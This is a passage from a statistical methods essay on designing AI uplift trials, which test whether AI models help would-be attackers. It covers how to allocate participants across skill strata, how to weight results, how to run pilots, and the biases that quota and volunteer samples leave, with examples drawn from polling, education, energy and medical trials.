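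Recruiting 150 novices would lower the standard error to 4.3 points, but the estimate would cover only novices, and 70 percent of attempts in the attacker model come from other people. Tipton and Mamakos note that standard power formulas lead researchers to favor uniform samples because they reduce the standard error. Once the target population is fixed, its variability is fixed too, and Tipton and Mamakos conclude that trials may need to be larger than the standard formulas suggest.

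### Optimal allocation

Proportional allocation ignores differences in how variable the outcomes are and in what participants cost. To take account of both, let $c_h$ be the cost per participant in stratum $h$. One more participant in that stratum reduces the variance by about $2w_h^2S_h^2/n_h^2$, so a dollar spent there reduces it by that amount divided by $c_h$. If a dollar achieved more in one stratum than in another, the team could improve the estimate by moving money between them. At the best allocation the reduction per dollar is therefore equal everywhere, which happens when

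$$n_h \propto \frac{w_h S_h}{\sqrt{c_h}}$$

*Fine Stratification of Survey Experiments* (Cytrynbaum 2026) proves a version of this rule for choosing which members of an eligible pool to enroll. When costs are equal, the rule is the Neyman allocation, long known in survey sampling.

In the example, if every participant costs the same, the allocation is about 29 novices, 66 partly trained people and 54 experienced people (149 after rounding), and the standard error is 6.6 points. Novices make up a smaller share of participants than of attackers because they nearly always fail, with or without AI, so a modest number is enough to estimate their uplift precisely.

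The improvement from 6.8 to 6.6 points is tiny. The variance under proportional allocation exceeds the minimum by $2/n$ times the variance of $S_h$ across the attacker model, so the two designs differ much only when outcomes vary far more in some strata than in others. For a pass-or-fail outcome, $S_h$ can't exceed 0.71, and it is small only when nearly everyone fails or nearly everyone passes in both arms. Most of the gain over reweighting comes from getting the shares roughly right, and even 50 people in each stratum would give a standard error of 6.9 points.

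A badly unbalanced design can still lose the precision gained by stratifying. The partly trained group has the largest share of attackers and the largest uplift, so a team might put 110 people there and 20 in each of the other two strata. The standard error would rise to 8.2 points, because those two strata represent 60 percent of the modeled attackers but would have only 40 participants between them.

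Differences in recruitment cost can affect the optimal allocation more than differences in variability. Suppose experienced people cost four times as much to recruit as anyone else. If recruiting a novice costs one unit, the volunteer sample of 105 novices, 30 partly trained people and 15 experienced people costs 195 units. For the same money, the optimal rule recruits 28 novices, 63 partly trained people and 26 experienced people. This sample has 117 participants instead of 150, but its standard error is 7.9 points instead of 10.1. Proportional allocation would recruit about 103 people and give a standard error of 8.2 points. The optimal rule divides each stratum's allocation by the square root of its cost per person, so a stratum that is four times as expensive gets half as many places relative to the others as it would at equal cost.

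All of these figures assume that the attacker model is right. If attackers instead have the same mix of skills as the volunteers, reweighting the proportional sample gives a standard error of 6.1 points at best, compared with 5.5 for the volunteer sample. This loss of 0.6 points is small compared with the 3.3 points gained if the model is right, so a team that finds the model even moderately plausible should probably recruit by stratum. The standard errors don't include uncertainty about the shares.

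### Balancing the arms within strata

Researchers can reduce chance error further by grouping similar people, both when recruiting them and when assigning them to arms. Cytrynbaum shows that recruitment strata should use traits that predict how much AI helps, whereas assignment should balance traits that predict how well people perform overall. In both steps, a few strong predictors work better than many weak ones, because close matches become harder to find as the number of traits grows.

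In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks. Nonverbal reasoning predicted success at cell culture among participants with only the internet, but there was no sign that it changed the effect of AI. This suggests that a reasoning test would be more useful for balancing the arms than for defining strata. If a pretest explained 20 percent of the variation in outcomes within strata, balancing on it could reduce the proportional design's standard error from 6.8 points to about 6.1.

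Cytrynbaum also describes how a team with more applicants than places can choose participants according to a plan. OpenResearch, which ran a large study of guaranteed income in the United States, found 14,573 people who were eligible and willing but could afford to enroll only 3,000, so it drew a stratified sample. An uplift trial could do the same by screening several hundred applicants, sorting them into strata, and choosing at random within each. This would not make up for a shortage of experienced applicants.

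### Weights for oversampled strata

Oversampling a stratum relative to its share of the attacker model makes the estimate more precise only if the analyst then weights its results back down to that share. The unweighted average over the optimal sample of 29, 66 and 54 would center on 15.3 points instead of 14, because partly trained and experienced people gain more from AI and are overrepresented in the sample. With 110 partly trained people and 20 in each other stratum, it would center on 17.3.

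The weights run from 0.83 for experienced people to 1.54 for novices in the optimal design, and from 0.43 for novices to 3 for experienced people in the volunteer sample. Both sets correct for the mix of strata, but large weights on a small, highly variable group increase the variance. Proportional allocation gives everyone a weight of 1, so the unweighted difference between the arms can be used if each stratum is split evenly between them.

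A team that oversamples should therefore publish its weights and weighted estimate together. A reader who sees only the raw success rates would mistake the effect of oversampling for a finding about attackers.

### Allocation for completing the whole chain

A trial usually measures one stage of an attack or a harmless substitute for it, while a decision-maker cares about completing the whole chain. Let $g_h$ be the chance that someone in stratum $h$ passes all the other stages. If AI changes only the measured stage, its effect on completion is $g_h$ times the measured uplift. The variance formula then needs $w_hg_h$ in place of $w_h$, and the optimal allocation becomes

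$$n_h \propto \frac{w_h\,g_h\,S_h}{\sqrt{c_h}}$$

The multiplier $g_h$ is the sensitivity of completion to the measured stage. In the five-stage example, where a person has the same chance $p$ at each stage, it equals $p^4$. If AI's effect at the measured stage is small, $S_h$ is roughly proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. At equal cost and equal shares of attackers, the number of places per stratum then varies as follows:

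| Success rate at each stage | Places relative to a stratum at 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 5.2 |
| 0.9 | 6.3 |
| 0.99 | 3.1 |

The peak is at 0.9, so the rule favors near-threshold profiles. People who fit these profiles are likely to pass the other stages, and their result at the measured stage is still uncertain enough to require a good number of participants. People at 0.99 are even more likely to pass the other stages, but their result at the measured stage is already nearly certain.

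A small share of attackers can outweigh this advantage. A stratum with a success rate of 0.8 gets the same number of places as one at 0.5 if it has about a fifth as many attackers. A stratum's priority also depends on which stage the trial measures. If its members have a success rate of 0.8 at four stages and 0.1 at the fifth, it should get six times as much priority in a trial of the fifth stage as in a trial of one of the others.

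In the three-stratum example, suppose the chance of passing the other stages is 1 percent for novices, 10 percent for partly trained people and 40 percent for experienced people. The target effect on completion is 2.6 percentage points, of which experienced people contribute 1.8. The optimal allocation would enroll about 2 novices, 34 partly trained and 114 experienced people. Its standard error for the completion effect would be 1.3 percentage points, compared with 1.8 for the proportional design.

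That allocation would be a poor choice for almost any other purpose. With one novice in each arm, the standard error for the average uplift at the measured stage is 13 points, larger than reweighting the volunteers would give. The design also relies on the values of $g_h$, which come from the attacker model or other studies and may be badly wrong. A team that wants both results could set a minimum for each stratum, perhaps 20 people, and use the completion formula to distribute the remaining places.

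### Guesses, pilots and staged enrollment

Optimal allocation requires success rates that nobody knows until the trial is over. Hong and colleagues planned their trial assuming that 18.8 percent of the internet-only arm and 40.4 percent of the AI arm would complete the core sequence of tasks. Specialists and experienced forecasters they surveyed expected 12 and 27 percent. The actual figures were 6.6 and 5.2 percent. But in cell culture, far more people succeeded without AI than the researchers had anticipated.

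These errors could affect allocation as well as power. The planned rates imply an $S_h$ of about 0.63, and the observed rates imply one of about 0.33. If this had been one of several strata and the guesses for the others had been right, the formula would have given it almost twice as many places relative to the others as it should have. If every guess had been too high by the same factor, the allocation would not have changed, because only the relative sizes of $S_h$ matter.

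Moderate departures from the optimal allocation reduce precision only slightly. If the team in the example guessed half the true $S_h$ for partly trained people, it would enroll about 37, 43 and 70 people, and the standard error would be 7.0 points instead of 6.6. A team that doesn't trust its guesses can instead assume equal variability in every stratum, which leaves only the attacker shares and the costs in the formula.

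A pilot, a trial run before the main one, can replace guesses with data, but a small pilot can easily make the allocation worse. In a pilot of 30 people, with five per arm in each stratum, there is a 46 percent chance that none of the ten novices succeeds. Their estimated $S_h$ would then be zero, and a team that followed the formula literally would recruit no novices for the main trial. *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots* (Cai and Rafi, 2022) studies the related problem of dividing participants between two arms. It finds that an allocation based on a small pilot can give less precise estimates than an even split, particularly when outcomes are about equally variable in both arms or when extreme values are common.

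In simulations based on four field experiments, Yamin (2026), in *When and How to Pilot*, found that following the estimates from a pilot of 30 in a stratified design raised the variance by 72 percent on average over the best possible allocation. Ignoring the pilot and keeping a balanced design raised it by at most 5.6 percent. Yamin's alternative is to calculate a range of plausible variability for each group and pick the allocation whose worst loss over those ranges is smallest. This allocation stays close to balance when the ranges are wide and moves toward the Neyman allocation as they narrow. In the simulations, its average loss never exceeded that of a balanced design by more than 0.09 percentage points.

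Yamin's rule of thumb is to pilot with about $n^{2/3}$ people out of a total budget of $n$, or 28 for a trial of 150. With Yamin's general-purpose 95 percent confidence ranges, a two-arm pilot of that size is too small to move the rule away from an even split, although Yamin also gives tighter ranges for pass-or-fail outcomes. For a trial of 150, a pilot is therefore more useful for checking whether anyone can finish the task than for fine-tuning stratum sizes. Hong and colleagues ran pilot tests and still misjudged the difficulty, and they suggest that realistic estimates may require larger pilots.

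Staged enrollment avoids using participants on a separate pilot. The team enrolls part of the sample in proportion to attacker share, then uses the success rates to revise the stratum sizes for the remaining participants. In the example, a first stage of 60 would contain 18 novices, 24 partly trained people and 18 experienced people. If the results pointed to the optimal allocation, the second stage would add 11, 42 and 36. A larger first stage would give better estimates but leave fewer places to reallocate, and the team can't shrink a stratum that has already passed its revised size.

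The people who revise the plan don't need to know which arm is doing better. If $\bar p_h$ is a stratum's success rate with both arms combined and $\Delta_h$ is its uplift, then

$$S_h^2 = 2\bar p_h(1-\bar p_h) - \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta_h^2$$

The last term is usually small. For partly trained people, the combined success rate is 30 percent, and leaving out the term gives 0.42 instead of the true 0.40. A statistician can therefore revise the allocation using only combined rates, so the team isn't tempted to chase an effect that looks promising halfway through.

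Some precautions make staging safer. The team should write down the revision rule before the trial begins and set a minimum size for each stratum. It can also calculate early success rates as though each arm had one extra success and one extra failure, so that a run of failures never produces an estimate of zero. It should randomize separately within each stage and, where possible, keep the AI system the same. The eight-week trial by Hong and colleagues gave its AI arm access to new models released during the trial. In a two-stage trial, new models could give the second group a different treatment from the first. Staging also takes time, so it suits tasks that last an afternoon better than laboratory work that lasts two months.

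### Comparing effects between strata

A design that estimates the overall effect well may still say little about whether AI helps one group more than another. Take two strata of equal size and variability, each with $n/2$ participants and half of the attacker model. The uplift in each stratum has variance $4S^2/n$. The overall effect is the average of the two, so its variance is

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\left(\frac{4S^2}{n} + \frac{4S^2}{n}\right) = \frac{2S^2}{n}$$

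The difference between the two effects has variance

$$\frac{4S^2}{n} + \frac{4S^2}{n} = \frac{8S^2}{n}$$

which is four times as large. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* accordingly warns that testing such a difference takes about four times the sample needed for the overall effect. This assumes that the difference is as large as the overall effect. If it is half as large, the trial needs 16 times as many people.

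In the three-stratum example, AI helps partly trained people 15 points more than it helps novices. With proportional allocation, the standard error of that difference is 13.9 points. A trial with the same proportions would need about 1,000 participants to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. The median trial in the interviews by Paskov and colleagues had 110. Detecting the overall effect of 14 points with the same reliability would take about 276 people recruited proportionally, or 615 reweighted volunteers. The guidelines recommend a stricter significance level of 0.5 percent for new claims about AI, which would raise the 276 to about 470.

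This is why a trial can miss real differences between groups. If the 153 participants in Hong and colleagues' trial had been split equally into two groups by prior experience, the effects in the two groups would have had to differ by about 44 percentage points, at the success rates observed for cell culture, to give the trial an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Their finding that experience made no clear difference is therefore weak evidence that it makes none, even within the narrow range of experience the trial allowed.

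A trial of ordinary size should treat the overall target effect as its main result and report the effect in each stratum with its interval. If the main purpose is to compare strata, the allocation should change. The attacker shares no longer matter, and with equal costs, a comparison of two strata is most precise when the number of people in each is proportional to $S_h$. Under the guidelines, teams should also name their comparisons in advance and test the difference between groups directly. A significant effect in one group and a nonsignificant effect in another is not enough to show a difference, since the two effects could easily be the same size.

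### Description over power

Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) doubt that uplift studies should aim for statistical precision at all. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, they argue for "description over power". For their pilot study, they recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had no experience of laboratory work. Five could use an AI model and the internet, and five had the internet alone. Over three days, the participants tried to insert a gene into harmless bacteria and get the bacteria to produce a protein. On the first attempt, three people in the AI group and one in the internet group completed all three days. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three.

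Chance alone would produce a first-attempt gap at least that large in favor of AI about 26 percent of the time. The staff also helped people who got stuck, so the success rates don't show what participants could have done alone. Romero-Severson and colleagues accept that the study lacked statistical power, but they think pursuing it would be a mistake in this kind of research. They argue that people differ too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and that success is too hard to measure, for a formal test to be informative. They also say that regulators and designers don't currently use uplift studies for go-or-no-go decisions that need a single clear answer.

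They would rather have researchers record what happens at each step, including the number and kind of mistakes people make and how they use the AI. Their own observations give this some support. While developing the protocol, they found that an AI model with video and voice kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had no such button. Volunteers also found its interruptions distracting and ended up relying on text. The researchers used observations like these, which even a precise comparison of success rates would not have provided, to suggest a possible safeguard in which a model refuses to give specific instructions for operating common laboratory equipment.

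Their advice on sample size follows from the same outlook. They propose making the AI group about as large as one divided by the chance that an attacker would give up after a failed attempt. For a determined attacker with a 1 percent chance of giving up, that means 100 people, which they say would detect uplift that occurs about 1 percent of the time. But there is no obvious reason for the chance of giving up to equal the frequency of uplift. Even if the two were equal, 100 people would give only a 63 percent chance of seeing a 1 percent event at least once. A 95 percent chance would take about 300 people.

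The differences between people that Romero-Severson and colleagues describe are a good reason to distrust small trials, and they strengthen the case for planning precision. Random assignment balances aptitude and motivation only on average, and with five people per arm, one unusually able participant can change an arm's success rate by 20 percentage points. In the formulas above, $S_h$ measures how much outcomes vary within a stratum, and a team can use it to work out how many people it needs to compare the arms usefully.

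Planning for precision also doesn't require a yes-or-no test. A team can choose a sample size that will make the confidence interval narrow enough to be useful, then report the whole interval. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends treating statistical evidence as a matter of degree. It also recommends collecting chat logs, screen recordings and interviews alongside the numerical results.

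The claim about go-or-no-go decisions is harder to defend when it is applied to AI developers, who have to judge whether a model has reached a threshold in their safety frameworks. If a trial finds no difference, they need to know whether it could have missed a dangerous effect, and a trial with ten participants can't rule out even a very large one.

Hong and colleagues combined the two approaches. Their main test was inconclusive because so few people in either arm completed the core sequence. But they had also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI arm had the higher completion rate at 21 of them. Using a statistical model of how far people progressed, they estimated an 81 to 96 percent probability that AI helped, depending on the task. The results for the 21 steps are not independent, since the same people attempted them all and few could reach a late step without passing the early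 ones. Even so, the detailed record was more informative than the pass rate for the full sequence, as Romero-Severson and colleagues would have predicted, and it was convincing largely because 153 people had been assigned at random.

Another analysis pooled the tasks and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. The upper end is perhaps more useful for a safety decision, because it suggests that these models did not triple a novice's chances, a conclusion that no amount of description from ten people could have supported.

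Romero-Severson and colleagues concede that a larger study captures more of what matters, other things being equal. They want varied participants, recognize that this requires a larger sample, and suggest that several institutions could run large studies together. Stratified recruitment would also serve their purposes. With only 15 experienced volunteers in the three-stratum example, about eight would have AI, and observers would have a 43 percent chance of never seeing a mistake that one in ten such people make. With 45 experienced participants, about 22 would have AI, and that chance would fall to 10 percent.

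## Quotas, planned samples and the bias that remains

A team can enroll the planned number of people in every stratum and still end up with people who don't represent the attackers in it. If the attacker model calls for 45 people with laboratory experience, the team still has to choose which 45 to enroll. The precision formulas in the previous section treat those 45 as a random sample of the attackers in that stratum, which no recruiter can obtain.

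### Three ways to fill a stratum

To select randomly within strata, researchers sort a list of the whole population into strata and draw names from each by chance. If everyone they draw agrees to take part, the recruits differ from the rest of their stratum only by luck, even on traits that nobody measured. In a quota design, researchers fix the number of places in each stratum and fill them with whoever volunteers. Researchers can also select typical cases, the people whose traits are closest to the middle of the stratum.

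Random selection is rare even where lists exist. *Stratified Sampling Using Cluster Analysis* (Tipton, 2014) cites a count of 273 social experiments, of which only seven chose their sites at random. Random selection is normally impossible for an uplift trial, because there is no list of attackers and attackers would not agree to take part. A team could draw at random from a list of recent biology graduates, but the sample would represent biology graduates, almost none of whom would ever attempt an attack. Drawing at random from several hundred applicants stops staff from favoring people who seem promising, but that sample represents only the applicants. Studies of insiders come closest to an exception, since an employer has a complete staff list, but the list doesn't show who would turn malicious.

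The remaining options are quotas and choosing typical cases. Typical cases are useful when a stratum has only a dozen places, because a random draw of 12 people can land far from the stratum's average. But Tipton shows that matching a trait's average removes bias only if the treatment effect changes linearly with that trait. If the effect also depends on the square of the trait, the sample must match the trait's spread too.

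In the five-stage attack chain described earlier, a stratum split between weak and strong people gained far more from the same help than a stratum of people with middling skill. A recruiter looking for typical members of the split stratum would enroll only people of middling skill, and the trial would miss most of the gain. Recruiters should therefore look for people across the stratum's whole skill range.

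### The bias within strata

Let $\Delta_h^R$ be the average uplift among the people recruited into stratum $h$, and $\Delta_h^A$ the average uplift among attackers in the same stratum. As before, $s_h$ is the stratum's share of participants and $w_h$ its share of the attacker model. The gap between the trial's unweighted average and the target effect is then

$$\sum_h s_h\Delta_h^R - \sum_h w_h\Delta_h^A = \sum_h (s_h - w_h)\Delta_h^R + \sum_h w_h(\Delta_h^R - \Delta_h^A)$$

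Perfect quotas make $s_h$ equal to $w_h$, so the sum containing $s_h - w_h$ disappears. Post-hoc reweighting has the same effect. Both leave

$$\text{remaining bias} = \sum_h w_h(\Delta_h^R - \Delta_h^A)$$

The participant shares don't appear in this expression, so changing the size of the strata can't reduce it.

Suppose the three-stratum trial from the previous section fills its quotas perfectly, but its volunteers enjoy working with chatbots more than attackers do. In two of the strata they therefore get more out of the AI:

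| | Novices | Partly trained | Experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of attacker model | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Share of participants | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Uplift among recruits | 5 points | 20 points | 15 points |
| Uplift among attackers | 5 points | 12 points | 10 points |
| Contribution to the bias | 0 | 3.2 points | 1.5 points |

The trial's estimate centers on 14 points, whereas the target effect is 9.3. In a trial of 150 people, this bias of 4.7 points is smaller than the standard error of 6.8, so chance is still the larger source of error. With 600 participants, the standard error falls to 3.4 points but the bias stays at 4.7. A 95 percent confidence interval would contain the target effect about 89 percent of the time with 150 participants, 72 percent with 600 and only 21 percent with 2,400, because larger samples narrow the interval but leave it centered, on average, on 14 points.

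In this example, the volunteers' unadjusted average would have been almost right. Without quotas, 70 percent of participants would be novices and the average would be 9 points, because having too many novices nearly cancels the effect of enthusiasm within the other strata. A team can't count on biases canceling, but when two biases oppose each other, correcting only one can make the estimate worse.

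Because the attacker shares add up to 1, the total bias can't exceed the largest gap in any stratum. If a team can defend a limit of 5 points on the gap in every stratum, the same limit applies to the bias in the whole estimate.

### Quotas on separate traits

Attacker models often give the share of attackers with laboratory experience and the share who are proficient with AI, but not the share with both. A team might then set a separate quota for each trait. Olsen (2022), in *Using Survey Data to Obtain More Representative Site Samples for Impact Studies*, proposes a similar approach for trials in schools. Researchers take the share of each type of school from a national survey and cap recruitment of each type slightly above its share. Once a type reaches its cap, recruiters turn away further schools of that type. In a hypothetical trial with 40 schools, if 16 percent of schools keep pupils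 with the same teacher for several years, the target would be 6.4 such schools. Olsen illustrates the method with invented trials and does not test how well it works.

Separate quotas can be exactly right while the combinations are badly wrong. In this invented example, 40 percent of both attackers and recruits have laboratory experience, and 50 percent of both are proficient with AI:

| | Share of attackers | Share of recruits | Uplift |
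|---|---|---|---|
| Both traits | 30% | 10% | 25 points |
| Laboratory experience only | 10% | 30% | 5 points |
| AI proficiency only | 20% | 40% | 5 points |
| Neither | 40% | 20% | 5 points |

The target effect is 11 points, but the trial's average is 7, because AI helps people with both traits most and the trial has too few of them. Separate quotas would be enough if each trait added a fixed amount to the uplift regardless of the other, but the value of one skill often depends on another, as in the five-stage chain.

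A team that knows what share of attackers has each combination of traits should set quotas for the combinations. Otherwise, it can record both traits for every participant and calculate the target effect for several plausible overlaps between the traits. That works only if each combination has enough participants, so it is worth setting a small minimum for people with both traits even when their share of attackers is unknown.

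### Misclassified skill

Errors in measuring skill put people in the wrong stratum, and a rare group's stratum can end up with a much higher share of misplaced people than the error rate suggests. Suppose 800 novices and 200 people with laboratory experience apply, and a pretest misclassifies 10 percent of each group. Of the 260 people labeled experienced, 80 (31 percent) are novices, because even a small fraction of the large novice group is many people relative to the small experienced group. Of the 740 labeled novices, only 20 (about 3 percent) are experienced.

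If the true uplift is 5 points for novices and 20 for experienced people, the trial will measure about 5.4 and 15.4 on average. With attacker shares of 40 and 60 percent, the overall estimate will average 11.4 points instead of 14. The measured difference between the strata also shrinks from 15 points to 10, so the trial needs more than twice as many participants to detect it.

Ling and colleagues list accurate measurement of traits among the assumptions behind reweighting. An analyst who reweighted volunteers using the same faulty labels would also get 11.4. A better measure helps both methods. In the example, suppose the 260 people labeled experienced took a second, independent pretest and only those who passed both were kept. That would leave 170 people, fewer than 5 percent of them novices, but it would also wrongly turn away 18 experienced people. Two similar tests would probably make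 some of the same mistakes, so combining a pretest with a check of work history should work better than repeating the same kind of test.

### Quota polls and random samples

Election polling allows a direct comparison between quotas and random selection, because the vote shows which predictions were right. In 1936 the magazine *Literary Digest* collected more than two million replies to a mail survey and predicted that Franklin Roosevelt would lose the American presidential election with about 43 percent of the vote. He won with more than 60 percent. George Gallup's quota sample was much smaller and put Roosevelt's share several points too low, but it correctly predicted his victory and was far more accurate than the *Digest*'s unplanned sample.

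Gallup's quota polls overestimated the Republican share in all four presidential elections from 1936 to 1948, by roughly two to six points. His final forecast in 1948 put Thomas Dewey about five points ahead of Harry Truman, who won by more than four. Interviewers had quotas for traits such as sex, age and economic status but chose whom to approach within each group, and Republicans seem to have been slightly easier to reach. Pollsters had also stopped interviewing too early to catch a late shift toward Truman, so the quotas don't explain the whole 1948 error. The consistent Republican tilt disappeared after Gallup introduced more random selection.

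British polls failed in a similar way in 2015. The final polls put the Conservative and Labour parties about level, but the Conservatives won by nearly seven points. The polling industry's own inquiry concluded that unrepresentative samples were the main cause, even though the pollsters had used quotas or weights to match the population on several traits. Two surveys that selected addresses at random found Conservative leads of about six and eight points. However, these surveys also made repeated attempts to reach people who were hard to find, and they interviewed people after the election, when some may have wrongly remembered voting for the winner. The comparison therefore favors random selection, but these other differences may explain some of the surveys' greater accuracy.

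An uplift trial is less exposed to selection bias than a poll. Any trait linked to both how people vote and whether they answer polls can bias a poll's estimate of support, whereas only traits that change how much AI helps can bias the estimated uplift. But estimates of the success rate in each arm are open to the same bias as polls.

### Planned samples of schools

Education research has developed planned sampling further than most fields, partly because government databases list nearly every American school. Tipton's method starts with such a list, for example the 65,134 regular middle schools in one federal database. An algorithm then groups similar schools into strata, comparing them on many traits at once. Recruiters rank the schools in each stratum by how close their traits are to the stratum's average, approach the closest first and move down the list when a school refuses.

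Tipton tested the method by comparing the samples it would have chosen with the actual sample in a completed experiment. The planned samples matched the population better on most traits and left fewer kinds of school unrepresented, even when many schools refused to take part. This is good evidence that planning improves the mix of participants. The test compared traits, not effects, so it doesn't show that the estimated effects would have been more accurate.

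The National Study of Learning Mindsets, an experiment with ninth-graders in American public schools, used this approach. *Treatment effect estimation with Multilevel Regression and Poststratification*, a 2021 paper on statistical adjustment, simulates a similar design with five strata of schools. The simulated sample scores near 0.9 on an index where 1 means that the sample and population match on the measured traits. The original study also had a high score.

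Refusals can reintroduce selection bias within strata. Tipton (2020) reports that in two other education studies, schools in medium-sized districts and those serving mostly low-income students were more likely to agree to take part. Tipton recommends recording refusals for later analysis and notes that the incentives needed may differ between strata.

Researchers have also checked effects directly, using a federal reading program called Reading First. *Estimates of External Bias in Impact Evaluations that Select Sites Purposively* (Bell, Orr and colleagues, 2012) used data on all school districts in 15 states to establish a benchmark for samples that researchers had not chosen at random. According to Olsen, later results from this work showed that the program's average effect was significantly smaller in those samples than across all the districts that received funding, so studying only the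 chosen districts would have understated it. This confirms that convenient samples can give wrong effects, although it doesn't test whether stratified recruitment would have corrected them.

### Samples with known, unequal probabilities

A trial's sample doesn't need to match the population's proportions if researchers know how likely each unit was to enter the trial. Robertson, Steingrimsson and Dahabreh (2022), in *Analyzing cluster randomized trials designed to support generalizable inferences*, studied trials that assign whole groups of people, such as nursing homes, to a treatment. They simulated 5,000 homes with about 100 residents each. A rare type made up 5 percent of the homes, but the researchers set its share of the trial at half. For a trial of 50 homes, each rare home had a 10 percent chance of selection and each common home about 0.5 percent.

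In the simulation, the treatment raises the outcome by about 42 percentage points in the rare homes and has no average effect in the others. The true average effect across all homes is about 2 points, so the trial's unweighted average of about 21 would be far too high. Over 1,000 simulated trials, weighting by the known probabilities removed nearly all the bias, even with only 50 homes.

Simple weighting gave much noisier estimates than weighting combined with a model that predicts outcomes from residents' traits. In trials of 50 or 100 homes, one common formula for the uncertainty gave confidence intervals that were too narrow, while repeatedly resampling the homes gave intervals of about the right width. An uplift trial that oversamples a small stratum could use the same techniques.

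An uplift trial can't copy the source of the weights. Robertson and colleagues' method removes bias because it selects homes at random from a complete list, so the homes in the trial represent the others of their type. They acknowledge that if selected homes can refuse, researchers have to assume that those that agree resemble those that don't. Uplift trials never invite attackers, so they have to rely on an even stronger form of this assumption.

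### Energy trials and the limits of reweighting

Energy conservation trials provide a discouraging test of reweighting with real effects. The company Opower mailed households letters that compared their electricity use with their neighbors' and suggested ways to save. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) analyzed 111 randomized trials of the program with 8.6 million households. The letters cut electricity use by an average of 1.71 percent in the first ten trials and 1.26 percent in the next 101.

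Allcott used detailed data on 508,000 households in the first ten trials to predict the average effect in the later trials. Reweighting those households to match the later ones gave a prediction 0.41 percentage points too high, so it removed little if any of the gap. A linear adjustment overshot by 0.66 points. Electrically heated homes had saved about one percentage point more in the early trials, and they made up 36 percent of homes at the later sites, compared with 12 percent at the early ones. The linear adjustment therefore raised the prediction, although the true effect had fallen.

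The household data left out much of what set the early sites apart. Utilities in environmentally minded areas were more likely to adopt the program, and their customers responded more strongly to it. Many utilities also started with their heaviest users, who had more to save, and expanded to others later. Quotas on the same household traits would probably have produced much the same error as reweighting, since both correct only for the traits they use. An even earlier study, of about 300 homes in a wealthy California suburb, found effects three to six times larger than those in the first ten Opower trials.

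Uplift trials could have the same problem if the easiest partners to recruit are university AI clubs or companies that already use chatbots heavily. *Selecting Experimental Sites for External Validity* (2024) numerically compares ways to choose trial sites. When researchers picked the sites with the largest predicted effects, policymakers who ignored how the sites were chosen did very poorly. Those who accounted for it did better, because some of the selected sites still provided information about the others. A team should therefore publish how it found its participants as well as their traits.

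Allcott's results still support using randomized trials, because randomized trials from other sites predicted the effect at a given site more accurately than nonrandomized comparisons from the site itself did.

### Choosing likely responders in medicine

Clinical researchers sometimes make a sample unrepresentative on purpose. In an enrichment design, they enroll patients who are likely to respond to a treatment or to have the outcome it is meant to prevent. If one patient in five responds and the others gain nothing, the average effect among all patients is one-fifth of the effect among responders. The required sample size is proportional to the inverse square of the effect, so a trial of all patients needs about 25 times as many participants as a trial of responders if outcomes are equally variable.

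A well-known case is the breast cancer drug trastuzumab, which targets HER2, a protein present at high levels in roughly one in five breast cancers. Its main early trial enrolled 469 women with advanced HER2-positive cancer, and adding the drug to chemotherapy raised median survival from 20.3 to 25.1 months. That result didn't show whether the drug would help women with less HER2. When laboratories later retested samples from other trials, some patients classified as HER2-positive turned out not to be, yet they also seemed to benefit. Researchers had to run a new trial of 3,270 women with low HER2 levels to settle the question, and it found no benefit.

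An uplift trial can recruit only people with near-threshold profiles. This improves the odds of detecting an effect, and the result can still provide a lower bound on the target effect, which is the average across the whole attacker model. If the profile makes up 30 percent of attempts and AI raises its success rate by 20 percentage points, the target effect is at least 6 points, provided that AI doesn't make the other attackers worse and that the recruits resemble attackers with the same profile. But a null result would leave the other 70 percent of attempts untested.

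Medical trials can also select for competence even when their results are meant to apply more widely. Allcott recounts two large trials in the 1990s of carotid endarterectomy, an operation to clear an artery in the neck. Hospitals and surgeons needed experience and low death rates to take part. The trials found the operation fairly effective, and its use nearly doubled, but death rates were significantly higher at hospitals outside the trials. For some patients there, drugs might have been better. An uplift trial that admits only careful, reliable laboratory workers could similarly misjudge attackers with the same training.

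### From lists of sites to individual volunteers

Some of these methods work without a list of the population. A team can set quotas from an attacker model, watch for empty strata during recruitment, record who declines and correct for deliberate oversampling. If it draws participants at random from screened applicants, with known probabilities, it can also estimate the average effect among all those applicants, but applying that estimate to attackers still requires assumptions.

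Random selection, Tipton's full ranking method and calculating selection probabilities all require a list of the target population. Dahabreh and colleagues show that researchers can sometimes use a separate random sample of people outside the trial instead. They can estimate the average effect among people outside the trial without knowing what fraction of them they sampled, as long as people with the same traits respond alike. Uplift researchers can't do this because nobody can survey a random sample of attackers. They take attackers' traits from the attacker model, and no statistical check on the participants can show whether that model is right.

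Individual volunteering also adds a stage of selection that most of the site studies lack. Opower's letters went to households automatically, and only about 0.6 percent of recipients opted out in the first year. The bias Allcott found came from which utilities joined and which customers they chose. In an uplift trial, a partner organization decides whether to advertise the study, each person then decides whether to apply, and vetting removes some of the applicants. The evidence from schools and utilities may therefore understate how far volunteers can differ from the people they represent.

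A team can at least plan for the differences it expects. *Experimental Site Selection under Directional Distribution Shifts* (2025) recommends naming specific threats before a study and choosing sites that limit the worst error those threats could cause. It suggests using earlier experiments, pilots and knowledge of the subject to judge which traits matter. In an uplift trial, one obvious threat is that advertisements about AI will attract enthusiasts. The team could recruit half of each stratum through these advertisements and half through notices for a paid problem-solving study, and explain the use of AI before anyone consents.

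Comparing the two halves would then give some evidence about selection within strata, but not much in a trial of ordinary size. With 150 participants in the three-stratum example, the uplift in the two halves would have to differ by about 38 points for the trial to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Mixing the channels also averages their biases instead of removing them. If one channel overstates the target effect by 8 points and the other by 2, the combined estimate will be 5 points too high.

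## How published uplift trials have recruited by skill

Most published uplift trials recruit participants of a single skill level. The few that include several levels usually also vary something else, such as the AI model or the task, which makes the levels hard to compare.

### Experts and students in one trial

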